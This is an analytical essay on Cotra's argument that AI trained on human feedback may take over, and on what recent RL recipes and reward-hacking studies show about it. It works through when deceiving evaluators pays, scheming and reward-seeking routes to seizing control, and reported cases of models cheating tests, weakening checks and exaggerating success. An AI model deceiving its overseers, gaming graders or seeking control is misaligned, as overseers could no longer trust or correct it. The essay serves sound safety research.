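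A LessWrong reader called Shiroe found this exasperating, objecting that machine-learning researchers work by experiment, while people in AI safety deny that they can learn anything from experiments until it is too late to matter. Cotra's replies were more favourable to experiments than the passage in her appendix. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce takeover risk to be empirical. But she found it hard to name an experiment on the models of the day that would both convince her that racing ahead with plain HFDT was safe and seem a fair test to people who disagreed with her.

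Cotra offered an example to show the difficulty. Researchers could train a model by any means they liked to pursue red things, then spend a while rewarding it for pursuing blue things. If the model went on pursuing red things, this would show that some motives can persist even when training rewards conflicting ones. She would then find it more plausible that an honest model could stay honest when dishonesty earned more reward. But she didn't expect sceptics of her story to accept the test as reasonable.

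Ordinary safety testing has a different weakness. If researchers train out one fault after another until similar faults stop recurring and they find no more, the training may have worked, or a clever model may have learned to anticipate the tests. Staging a fake chance to seize power might not help, because a model could wait for a sign too expensive to fake. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, suggested factoring an extremely large number, which will probably happen one day but would cost too much to do just for a test.

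Cotra gives decent reasons why the conditional claim is hard to refute, but those reasons also limit what her own side can say. She accepts that the cases worried people like to cite, in which models found unintended ways to earn reward, were mostly harmless and easy to correct, and that optimists can reasonably find them comforting. The claim therefore has to rest mainly on the quality of its argument. The excuse about mice will also stop applying once models have enough situational awareness to play the training game, because researchers can run informative experiments on those models.

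Her four-step test has a flaw of its own. It asks optimists to predict exactly what a model will do instead of playing the training game, but someone might doubt her conclusion because they think the outcome is unpredictable. One commenter on the essay took this view, and divided the possible behaviour of a general AI trained by HFDT as follows:

- 30 per cent: basically fine, or unstable in ways that are easy to manage
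- 30 per cent: unstable, hard to manage and seriously bad, but not catastrophic
- 30 per cent: unstable, with some catastrophic behaviour
- 10 per cent: settles into some kind of catastrophic behaviour

The commenter said they hadn't thought much about these numbers and would probably change them substantially after a couple of hours' thought. They read Cotra as giving the last outcome a probability of more than 50 per cent. Their main objection was that she seemed to assume Alex would act like a planner pursuing some fairly simple goal, when most possible patterns of behaviour don't fit that description.

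The commenter and Cotra are closer on the total danger than they appear. The commenter gives a 40 per cent chance to outcomes that include catastrophic behaviour, and thinks catastrophe is very likely in those cases, because people would probably build such systems several times and see a range of behaviours. Cotra puts the chance of takeover above 50 per cent, on the further assumptions that companies race and make only a naive safety effort. Whatever happens, a single outcome could do little to show whether 40 or 55 per cent was the better estimate.

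Cotra and the commenter differ much more over how a catastrophe would come about, and researchers could investigate that without waiting for one. They could train the same situationally aware model many times from different random starting points, with rewards that sometimes favour deception. The results would support Cotra if nearly every copy learned to play the training game, and the commenter if the copies behaved in many different ways, even if some of those ways were alarming.

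## Which steps of the takeover argument rest on the training recipe?

Cotra gets from training to takeover in three steps, each of which uses some features of the recipe and ignores the rest.

| Step | Features of the training that it uses |
|---|---|
| Training produces situational awareness | Varied data and tasks, research on machine learning itself, and frequent contact with human evaluators |
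| Situational awareness leads to playing the training game | Rewards that sometimes favour behaviour the designers don't want, and RL strong enough to change how the model behaves |
| Playing the training game leads to seeking control | Practice at long-range planning, access to the outside world after deployment, and continuing rewards and retraining |

A step in the takeover argument depends on a feature of the training recipe if, without that feature, the step can't be derived from the remaining assumptions, even by a different route. Otherwise, the feature is incidental to that step. New assumptions can't be added to repair the step, because enough of them would rescue any argument.

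Removing features one at a time can mislead, though. An airliner can fly on either of its two engines, so switching them off one at a time would suggest that it needs neither.

### Learning that it is in training

Situational awareness comes in degrees. Cotra puts simple video-game characters at the bottom, since they show no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3 could be prompted to identify itself as a language model from OpenAI, but it couldn't consistently predict text about its design and training. A dog may know that stealing food is safer when nobody is watching, and schoolchildren can draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. Cotra expects Alex to develop much greater situational awareness than the schoolchildren have.

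Alex can learn from technical papers as well as from its ratings and its research on machine learning. Its evaluators probably also teach it that it is a model in training, because knowing this makes it a better assistant.

Alex could learn how training works from the papers, the human ratings and its own machine-learning research, so removing either the ratings or the research would still leave it two sources. Magma could try to hide all three, but Cotra expects that less obvious clues would remain, and that very thorough censorship would destroy much of Alex's economic value.

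The step doesn't depend on any single source of information, but it does need a model that has broad knowledge and can reason about it. If a company built its research system from many narrow models, one of them might do useful work on proteins without learning anything about raters or rewards.

### When does deception pay?

The central step, from situational awareness to playing the training game, depends on a comparison of rewards. Cotra makes this comparison in words, but the arithmetic from the software task also applies to deception in general.

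Suppose Alex can either answer a question honestly or deceive its evaluators, and count the reward for honesty as zero. Deception gains an extra g if it succeeds. Evaluators catch it with probability c, and it then costs L. On average, deception earns:

(1 − c)g − cL

This is more than honesty earns when (1 − c)g exceeds cL. Collecting the terms that contain c gives g > c(g + L), so deception pays when:

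c < g/(g + L)

As an invented example, let the gain from an undetected deception, g, be 0.5 and the loss from a detected one, L, be 1. Honesty is then better if evaluators catch more than 0.5/1.5, or one third, of deceptions. If they catch 10 per cent, each attempt gains 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35 on average. If they catch 40 per cent, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.1, a net loss.

Now suppose that Alex meets both kinds of case equally often.

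| Policy | When c is 0.1 | When c is 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always deceptive | 0.35 | −0.1 | 0.125 |
| Deceptive only when it pays | 0.35 | 0 | 0.175 |

The selective policy copies the honest one whenever deception would lose reward on average, so its average reward is at least as high as the honest policy's. It earns more if deception increases average reward in even one kind of case, so the honest policy can match it only if Magma has removed every such case.

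Cotra doubts that ordinary safety measures could remove them all. In one of her examples, Alex talks to 8-year-olds while 11-year-olds judge its honesty, then to the 11-year-olds while 14-year-olds judge, and so on. Magma hopes that Alex will learn to be honest with everyone, because someone better informed is always watching. But Magma will run out of better-informed people, and Alex knows this. It can behave as if the best available judges were always watching, and deceive people only where it could fool those judges too.

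Similarly, Magma could use judges with many different biases, hoping the biases would cancel out. But Alex could still guess who was judging a particular episode, and some tactics, such as flattery, work on almost everyone.

If honesty and playing the training game earned equal rewards, training would not favour either policy. Cotra thought that playing the training game would still be more likely, but she didn't argue for this.

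The comparison has three requirements. First, the reward must sometimes diverge from what the designers intend, or g would never be positive. This is easy to satisfy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions are rarely perfect and often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. A manager who wants good research but rewards long reports makes this kind of mistake.

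The model must also be able to recognise when deception is worthwhile. Suppose c is 0.1 in one case out of ten and 0.4 in the other nine. A model that can't tell them apart faces an average c of 0.37, which is above one third, so it does best by always being honest. A model that classifies 80 per cent of each kind correctly, and deceives whenever a case looks safe, gains about 0.01 per case. It breaks even at 72 per cent accuracy and loses slightly at 70 per cent. Cotra's argument therefore requires situational awareness first, because a model that understands its evaluators poorly would do better by being honest with them.

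Finally, training has to find the highest-reward policy. The table shows which policy gets the most reward, but RL can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes tries. Several objections below concern this requirement.

The comparison applies just as well to a model that answers one short question at a time. It doesn't depend on week-long episodes, an imitation stage or one giant training run, although those features may matter in other steps of the argument.

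### Two routes to takeover

Deception of this kind does limited harm in the lab. For a takeover, Alex must also want something that human control prevents it from getting. Cotra describes one route to takeover for a model that seeks reward and another for a model with different motives.

On the reward-seeking route, Alex still makes plans after deployment to earn as much reward as possible, as it did in the lab. Training works only if humans reward better work more than worse work, so they can't always give Alex the maximum, and it would earn more reward by controlling the rewards itself.

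What the model would need to control depends on what it counts as reward. If it cares about the number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre and edit the records. If it cares about people entering high scores, it could take those people hostage. If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it could show them fake logs. Cotra thinks most versions of this motive would eventually lead the model to favour taking control.

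One LessWrong commenter objected that seizing a data centre, or even the whole of Magma, sounds much easier than seizing control of humanity. That seems right, but Alex would then have to defend the data centre against everyone who wanted it back. Cotra explained in another comment that she used "takeover" to mean the measures an AI would take to stop humans regaining control. She wasn't at all confident that the AI would go on to kill everyone.

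People might also be able to dissuade a model that wants only reward from taking over by giving it what it wants. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, points out that this often takes few resources while humans stay in charge. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends doing this, but warns that it won't work indefinitely. Once such models are vastly more powerful than humanity, there is still a high risk that they will take control.

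The reward-seeking route also depends on how far ahead Alex looks. A model that cares only about reward within a one-hour episode gains nothing from controlling its rewards next year. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes an even more short-sighted model, which cares only about the return on its current action.

Magma can accidentally lengthen the horizon by correcting rewards later. Carl Shulman, whom Cotra credits with many of her key arguments, pointed this out in a comment on her essay. If someone can rewrite the reward for an old episode, even a model with a short task has an incentive to influence who will control the records in future. It might help other AIs take over to avoid being punished by them with a low reward.

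On the other-motives route, training leaves Alex with aims of its own, much as evolution left humans wanting sex, friendship and money rather than as many descendants as possible. Human control would get in the way of most such aims.

Cotra accepts that Alex might want to help people, but even a benevolent Alex would have had to play the training game, because training would push against any goal that reduced its reward. By the end of the lab phase, a model that wanted to help people and a model that wanted something bizarre could behave identically, so the rewards couldn't favour either one. She thinks a wish to help is likelier than a random goal such as making paperclips, since it would have earned reward early in training. But curiosity or a drive to finish tasks quickly would have earned reward early in training too.

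Alex might also have moral rules against seizing power. Some people find this likely because few humans are psychopaths. Cotra replies that humans under the near-total control of a group with different values wouldn't need to be psychopaths to rebel. She compares an Alex that willingly left humans in full control to a hostage with Stockholm syndrome, who has become loyal to their captors.

To compare how much the two routes depend on the recipe, suppose Magma stops all training on the day it deploys Alex and never scores it again. A reward-seeker would then have much less reason to seize the scoring system, unless it thought training might resume, but a model that wanted to make scientific discoveries would still have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

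The other-motives route therefore depends less on the recipe. It doesn't matter who sets the rewards, how long the episodes are, or whether training continues after deployment, as long as training produces a capable planner with lasting aims and doesn't reliably select the right ones. But this route relies more on guesses about which aims a model would acquire.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it plays the training game to gain power later. He considers schemers the most frightening kind of misaligned model, but thinks reward-seekers might plausibly try to seize control too. He estimated a probability of about 25 per cent that training a capable, goal-directed model by methods much like Cotra's baseline would produce substantial scheming.

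One reason to expect schemers is that a very wide range of goals would give a model some reason to scheme, while a model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) attacks this "counting argument". The argument has a gap, because we can't infer much from the number of possible goals without knowing how training chooses among them. There are many more ways to misspell "necessary" than to spell it, but people who practise the word mostly get it right. Cotra's version has the same gap. She argues that the rewards wouldn't select for benevolence, and then has to guess what else about the training might.

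### Does reward become the model's goal?

The reward-seeking route assumes that a model trained with reward will come to pursue reward as a goal. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this doesn't generally happen, because reward strengthens the thinking that led to it, and that thinking need not be about reward.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to the rubbish when the button is pressed, so training strengthens habits such as grabbing things that look like rubbish. Later, the robot may work out what the button does. But it still cares about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor.

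Turner argued that training could select models for high reward without making reward their overriding goal, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their overriding goal. He also thought that people relied too much on theorems showing that RL will find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume far more exploration than is possible in the real world, where a machine that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself. The limit on exploration also challenges the central step, because RL can't strengthen a deception that Alex never attempts.

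In the comments on her essay, Cotra told Turner that she was agnostic about whether Alex would value reward for its own sake. Her claim, which she called "behavioral", was that training would favour working out how to get the most reward over always doing the nice thing. Turner objected that some neuroscientists know they could get more reward by stimulating their own brains, but don't do it.

Christiano defended something closer to Cotra's view in a comment under Turner's essay. He argued that once a model understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform simply trying to complete the task, so training should come to favour reward-seeking. He thought the comparison with humans was weak evidence, because many things besides RL seem to shape what people want.

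Much of this disagreement is about how often the reward departs from the task. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found it plausible that a model would adopt the task as its goal if the reward matched the task almost perfectly, except when the model seized the scoring system itself. He found this less plausible if small differences were constant, because a model that thought about reward could then almost always do slightly better. Cotra expects these small differences, writing that in basically every complex training episode, a model could gain a little by thinking about its reward and not being entirely frank.

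Turner's account also fits language models less well than it fits his robot. The robot starts RL with no concept of reward, but a pretrained model may have read a great deal about it, so RL can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner said in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He has since accepted the point, but he still doesn't expect ordinary RL to produce a model that puts the reward signal above everything else.

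Even if Turner is right, motives other than reward could still lead to takeover. A robot that cares about rubbish has a reason to control the button, since other people could change what it cares about by pressing it. The researcher Quintin Pope makes this point in a footnote to Turner's essay, where he describes the behaviour as seeking power rather than reward.

### Does the model need a simple goal?

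Both routes assume that Alex will pursue a fairly simple goal. The commenter who gave Cotra's predicted outcome only a 10 per cent chance doubted this. Almost any behaviour counts as pursuing some goal, if the goal can be as odd as taking this action in these exact circumstances. Goals like that aren't dangerous. Cotra's argument requires Alex to pursue a more open-ended goal that extra power would help it achieve.

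*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) notes that several rival views about AI motives share a justification, since a model with any of these motives would behave in ways that RL rewards. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three such kinds of model:

- Fitness-seekers want to be the model that training selects, or want something close to that, such as reward.
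- Schemers want the same thing as a means to long-term power.
- Kludges pursue a patchwork of narrower aims that did well in training, such as hard-coding the answers to tests or flattering the user.

A kludge could learn to deceive its evaluators routinely in the lab, as the reward comparison predicts, and still have no motive to seize a data centre. The argument's step from deception to takeover would then fail.

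Great ability doesn't require unlimited ambition either. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will...* describes a chess player that considers only legal moves. However well it plays, it will never try to hack its way out of the game. But a research programme has no list of legal moves, and Magma wants Alex to find solutions that its engineers wouldn't expect, so keeping Alex's concerns narrow is harder, though not impossible.

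Cotra agreed that the psychology of early transformative models would be messy. But she expected the drives that lead most reliably to reward to override the others whenever they conflict. For example, if Alex wanted both to help people and to earn reward, it would stop helping when helping would earn it less reward.

The variety of Alex's tasks may matter. A comment under *Physics of RL* (2026), a simple mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, suggests that RL on diverse tasks could favour general habits of thought. Thinking about reward is useful in chess, programming and business advice, so training on one could strengthen the habit for all three, whereas a trick for passing software tests helps only with software. This depends on whether learning carries over from one kind of task to another.

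Alex could also end up with a mixture of motives. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which imagines a training setup similar to Cotra's, considers models that constantly weigh several goals against one another and models that follow different goals in different circumstances. A model that wants reward only while it solves mathematics problems might never act on that desire while running a factory. But mixed motives aren't necessarily safe, and Redwood Research thinks much of the risk comes from models that are only partly fitness-seeking and otherwise benign.

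This objection is more damaging than Turner's to Cotra's claim that takeover is more likely than not. Someone can accept the whole reward comparison, including routine deception in the lab, and still doubt that Alex would have any use for permanent control. Cotra's ranking of drives is a reasonable guess about which would win a conflict during training, but it doesn't show that the winning drive would call for seizing power.

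### Might training favour honesty anyway?

Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to improve its score. It doesn't search every possible model for the best one, so it might produce an honest model even when a deceptive one would score higher.

One argument is that honesty is simpler, because a liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. Cotra thinks this could matter if honesty and deception earned nearly equal rewards, but not if deception earned substantially more. Most people rarely gain much from elaborate lies, but people can sustain them when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do.

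The size of the advantage therefore matters. Suppose that deception earns 0.35 more than honesty on average, as before, but Alex gets a chance to use it in only one task out of 100. The selective policy then earns 0.0035 more per task than honesty. If the time or effort spent looking for these chances lowers the average by 0.005 per task, honesty earns more overall. The claim that honesty can at best tie holds only if looking doesn't lower the average at all. Cotra avoids this problem by expecting opportunities to be common.

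Alex might also form honest habits early, while it is still too unskilled to deceive people without being caught. Children learn not to steal when adults can easily catch them, and most still don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it. Cotra replies that Alex might instead form some other habit that happened to earn reward early on, and that even a real dislike of trickery might not survive a long period in which trickery earned reward. Alex also knows far more than a child when RL begins. It has already read a great deal, perhaps including many papers on RL, so it might start pursuing reward almost at once.

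Cotra's second reply treats the imitation stage, in which Alex copies Magma's employees, only as a source of knowledge, but that stage could also teach habits. If the employees are mostly honest at work, Alex will start RL with some honest habits as well as knowledge of reward. Cotra could still be right that the habits would wear away, but the recipe gives them a better start than her reply suggests.

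Some researchers are more generally optimistic because gradient descent has often worked better than theory led them to expect. For example, very large models might have just memorised their training examples, but they turned out to cope well with unfamiliar data. Cotra accepts this record, but she thinks it shows that training has been surprisingly good at producing models that earn high reward. She is worried about cases where a model can earn high reward without behaving well.

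Ivan Vendrov, a commenter on Cotra's essay, based an argument on the small steps themselves. If a model's abilities also grow gradually, it will be a clumsy deceiver before it is a skilled one. Evaluators will catch and penalise the clumsy attempts, and training will move the model towards honesty. Another commenter, dsj, replied that behaviour could still change suddenly. A model might consider deception but stay honest because it correctly judges that it would probably get caught. A small improvement in its skill could then make deception worthwhile.

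With g at 0.5 and L at 1, the model would start to deceive once the chance of getting caught fell below one third. A drop from 34 to 33 per cent would take it from honesty in every case of this kind to deception in all of them. Until then, evaluators would see no failed attempts to penalise and would get no warning from the model's good record.

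## Does it matter whether people or automatic checks supply the reward?

Cotra wrote in 2022 that many machine-learning researchers saw a high risk of misalignment in fully automated rewards but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. She agreed that including human feedback was an improvement but thought the default version was still highly dangerous, so she focused on human feedback, the part of the reward that her readers trusted. She also expected developers to combine human feedback with automated signals, and forecast that human feedback would be "especially important" in that mixture.

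One of the most influential published recipes of 2025 relied mainly on the automated signals.

### Learning from automatic checks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is RL in which an automatic check supplies the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual imitation of worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might hold the model back. For each question, the training went like this:

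1. The model wrote 16 separate answers, each with its reasoning.
2. A program checked the results. It compared the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran code against a set of tests.
3. Each answer earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't, plus a reward for laying out the reasoning in the required format.
4. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the average for the group. It made above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

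Nobody judged the reasoning itself. The method is called group relative policy optimisation, and the strength of the push on each answer comes from a short formula:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, m is the average reward in the group, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards in the group vary. A positive Aᵢ makes the answer more likely. For a group of 16, leaving out the reward for format, the formula gives these values:

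| Correct answers | Average reward | Push on each correct answer | Push on each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 0.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

Training reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers to that question are rare. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper proposing a refinement of the method, points out that the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are right or all are wrong.

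R1-Zero trained on 32 questions at a time for 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. An expert interviewed for Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* called R1, which DeepSeek built with the same method, "quite influential" among AI researchers.

The formula scores a cheat the same as any other success. Suppose that four of 16 programs pass their tests, and one of the four does so by printing the expected outputs without solving the problem. It gets a push of +1.73, the same as the three honest programs. If the problem is so hard that only the cheat passes, its push rises to +3.87, so group-relative scoring reinforces a cheat most strongly on the problems that the model can't yet solve honestly.

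### Models that grade other models

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it did less well at writing and general questions, where no program can check the result. A commentator in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* explained the difference by saying that people's preferences about text are subjective, while a program can verify answers in mathematics and code.

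DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, and in the final stage it used reward models for the tasks that no program could check. The helpfulness reward model learned from the choices of an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of people's choices. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair of replies four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference.

The company used these rewards in only the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. For the same reason, it avoided learned reward models altogether for reasoning tasks. DeepSeek thus trusted automatic checks more than a model of human preferences. The researchers Cotra had in mind trusted automatic checks less, but they were worried about misalignment, whereas DeepSeek wanted a score that would stay accurate through a long training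 run.

Developers increasingly give the grading model a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds such criteria in the technical reports on four Chinese model families (Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4), but notes that developers often document the practice only partially. DeepSeek-V4's developers used rubrics and a model-based grader for tasks that are hard to verify. GLM-5's developers defined criteria for conversation and role-play, including creativity, coherence and consistency over a long dialogue.

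Suppose a user asks for a condolence letter, and the rubric gives 2 points for naming the person who died, 4 for including a specific memory, 2 for offering practical help, and 2 for not telling the reader how to grieve. The model has been given only the dead man's name. An honest letter leaves a gap for the user to add a memory and scores 6. Another letter describes a fishing trip that never happened and scores 10, because the grading model can check whether the letter includes a memory but not whether the memory is real. When the training algorithm compares the two letters, it makes the model more likely to invent memories.

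Models have also begun to write the rubrics. *Writer-R1* (2026) describes a small model trained on 19,000 rubrics from a larger model. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its writing to meet the small model's rubrics, the results scored 0.864, against 0.838 with human-curated rubrics. With the older DeepSeek-V3, the two kinds of rubric tied. The test used rubrics only to guide revision, so it doesn't show how well they would work as a training reward, when a model has thousands of chances to find their gaps.

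### Where do people still give scores?

Companies still buy human ratings in large quantities. Lambert describes them spending hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. A contract he considers small, worth about $500,000, might provide weekly batches of comparisons for six weeks. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models. Users also contribute when an app asks which of two replies is better or offers a thumbs-up button, although companies may use those answers only to evaluate a model, not to train it.

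People mostly rate qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and taste, and their biases affect the ratings. According to Lambert, raters tend to prefer longer answers, give too much weight to how an answer begins, and favor replies that agree with them.

Other human work now happens earlier in the process. According to Lambert, the other main use of human data is now to supply prompts, which determine the topics the model practises on, and tasks at the limit of what models can do. Someone who writes a hard programming problem and its tests may affect the reward for thousands of attempts without reading any of them.

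### Was human feedback "especially important"?

If the test is whether human judgement helps set the reward for at least a quarter of the computing power used for RL, the result for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is undecided. Calculating that share requires knowing, among other things, the balance between human and AI preference data, which Lambert writes is unknown for the latest models.

In DeepSeek's published recipe, programs scored the reasoning tasks, and a language model made the comparisons behind the helpfulness reward. People still made many of the important decisions, including which problems to use, what guidelines to set for safe replies, and whether to add a reward for sticking to one language. That reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer answers they can read.

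A person choosing an automatic test isn't enough to count as human feedback, because training with only automated rewards falls outside HFDT. If it were enough, Cotra's forecast could hardly have been wrong, since people also choose the score in every video game that a model learns to play.

Her forecast therefore looks wrong for mathematics and programming, at least in the best-documented case, but probably right for conversation. She was clearly right that developers would mix the two kinds of reward. Her list of possible rewards included the outputs of other models, but she doesn't seem to have expected this third source, in the form of models applying written criteria, to take over so much of the judging.

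### Taking the human raters out of the story

Even if people never scored any of Alex's work, Alex would still have a reason to play the training game, provided the rest of Cotra's story stayed the same. Alex benefits from cheating when it raises the score and the chance of getting caught is low enough, whether the score comes from a person or a test suite. The kind of mistake Alex can exploit depends on which of them does the scoring.

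| Source of the score | Ways to score well without doing the task properly |
|---|---|
| A person, or a reward model trained on people's choices | Flattery, a confident tone, extra length |
| An automatic test | Printing the expected outputs, changing the test, looking up the answer |
| A model with a rubric | Meeting the criteria in appearance only, as with the invented fishing trip |

Some of these mistakes are very hard to foresee. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, retells OpenAI's account of why several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and that model happened to give higher scores to replies that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then used some of the resulting text to train new models, which spread the habit.

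This step of the argument therefore doesn't depend on human scoring. Errors in tests and grading models can play the same role as errors in human judgement, and this requires no new assumption because Cotra's recipe already included automated rewards. Critics who accepted that automated rewards were dangerous, but were optimistic because people would do the judging, have less reason for optimism if people do less of it.

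Cotra's argument carries over less well to automatic checks that are nearly perfect. In her *Appendices*, she accepts that demanding a proof would probably work well in mathematics and physics, where demonstrations are unusually easy and decisive. A model trained only on formal proofs would have few chances to gain from cheating. But Magma also wants its model to give business advice and work on biology, and Cotra doubts that decisive proofs are possible in much of biology, economics or policy. In those subjects, a persuasive wrong answer can also do well with a human judge or a grading model.

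Automatic checks remove an important part of the story, the direct incentive to manipulate people. Flattery can earn reward from people but not from a program that runs tests. A model rewarded only by such programs could become an expert at fooling them without ever practising on a person, but the later steps of Cotra's argument require a model that is willing and able to deceive people.

Some of that incentive would remain. If engineers read samples of the model's work and penalise the cheats they find, the model gains by hiding its cheats from them. And a grading model trained on human writing or choices may share human weaknesses, so tricks that work on the grader might also work on people.

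Automatic scoring also makes the blatant tricks in the *Appendices* more important, such as editing the logs of Alex's actions before anyone reviews them. Cotra doubted that Alex would often use such tricks, partly because ordinary manipulation might be easier. When the evaluator is software, ordinary manipulation is often impossible, and tampering with the software may be the easiest way to cheat.

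### Did human feedback teach models to mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that RLHF taught language models to mislead human judges, in what they called the first systematic study of the problem (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*). They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another model to write short programs. Human judges then assessed outputs from before and after the RL, without knowing which was which. The 35 judges of the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes per program and could run the code.

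After the training, people approved more of the outputs, by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The judges also became much more likely to accept a wrong one:

| Task | What supplied the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | A reward model trained on judgements of this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
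| Reading questions | A reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the judges tried. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for actually being correct, its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

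The last row of the table describes an automatic check. Wen and colleagues used it because they didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model. It imitated the students, who mostly tried two or three simple tests on each program. If the result holds, a model can learn to produce errors that people miss even when no person scores its outputs during training.

The results for the reading task are now in serious doubt. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported several faults in their ICLR blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to about 480 before giving them to the model. When the three checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it classified 86 to 88 per cent of them as no longer containing enough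 information to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the version of the experiment that used chatbot users' preferences. They restored the full passage, so the model could earn reward by answering correctly. They also switched to a newer model, asked it to reason before answering, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. In the original experiment, it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 per cent.

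In their summary, they blame the original result entirely on the faults, which is more than their evidence supports. In another run they put the faults back but kept the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but even with the faults back, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. So the newer model or the way they prompted it must have made some difference. They also repeated only one of the three versions and used no human judges. For the programming task, they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers. This might explain the tangled programs, but they didn't repeat the training.

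The original study's first author told Fluri, Chandna and Carroll that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. The three replied that those judges had other help, and that the paper never mentions the choice.

Even if the original result had held up, it would be weak evidence for Cotra's scenario, in which Alex knows the right answer and hides it because the evaluators would score it lower. The reading model usually had no way of knowing the right answer, so it learned to bluff, which can mislead people badly but isn't the same as concealing something. The ICLR Blogposts re-examination still accepts that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

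### How often do models cheat on automatic checks?

The evidence here is much stronger. Rogero collected it for MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, so he isn't neutral. But most of the measurements come from other organisations.

In June 2025, METR published a comparison of how often a model cheated under different instructions. It cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 95 per cent when asked to use only methods that the task's designer would have intended, and 70 per cent when told not to "reward hack". In early 2026, METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode. In June 2026, the software company Cursor had an auditing model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a well-known set of programming problems. The auditor judged that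 Opus had found a known solution instead of working one out in 63 per cent of the successful attempts.

These percentages describe particular tests, and some tests are much easier to cheat on than others. In real coding sessions, the research group Transluce found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work, but it rated just under 2 per cent of sessions as severe. The studies also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's models. The benchmark paper ImpossibleBench found the same, except for Anthropic's models, while SpecBench found that more capable models cheated less.

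High rates of cheating don't by themselves show that a model is playing the training game. A model might print the expected outputs out of habit, because this worked in training, without considering what the grader rewards. A study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tests this more directly. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's model o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded, then tested what the model did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training went on. This is the behaviour Cotra predicted, with an algorithm in place of the human evaluator.

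### Can researchers produce cheating on purpose?

*Investigating reward hacking* suggests that RL on flawed tests does not reliably teach models to cheat. In this study, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to make models learn to cheat this way and mostly failed. It built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of flaw in the checking programs, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. It then trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many ways. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless EleutherAI told them to look for flaws. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the faulty checks had missed.

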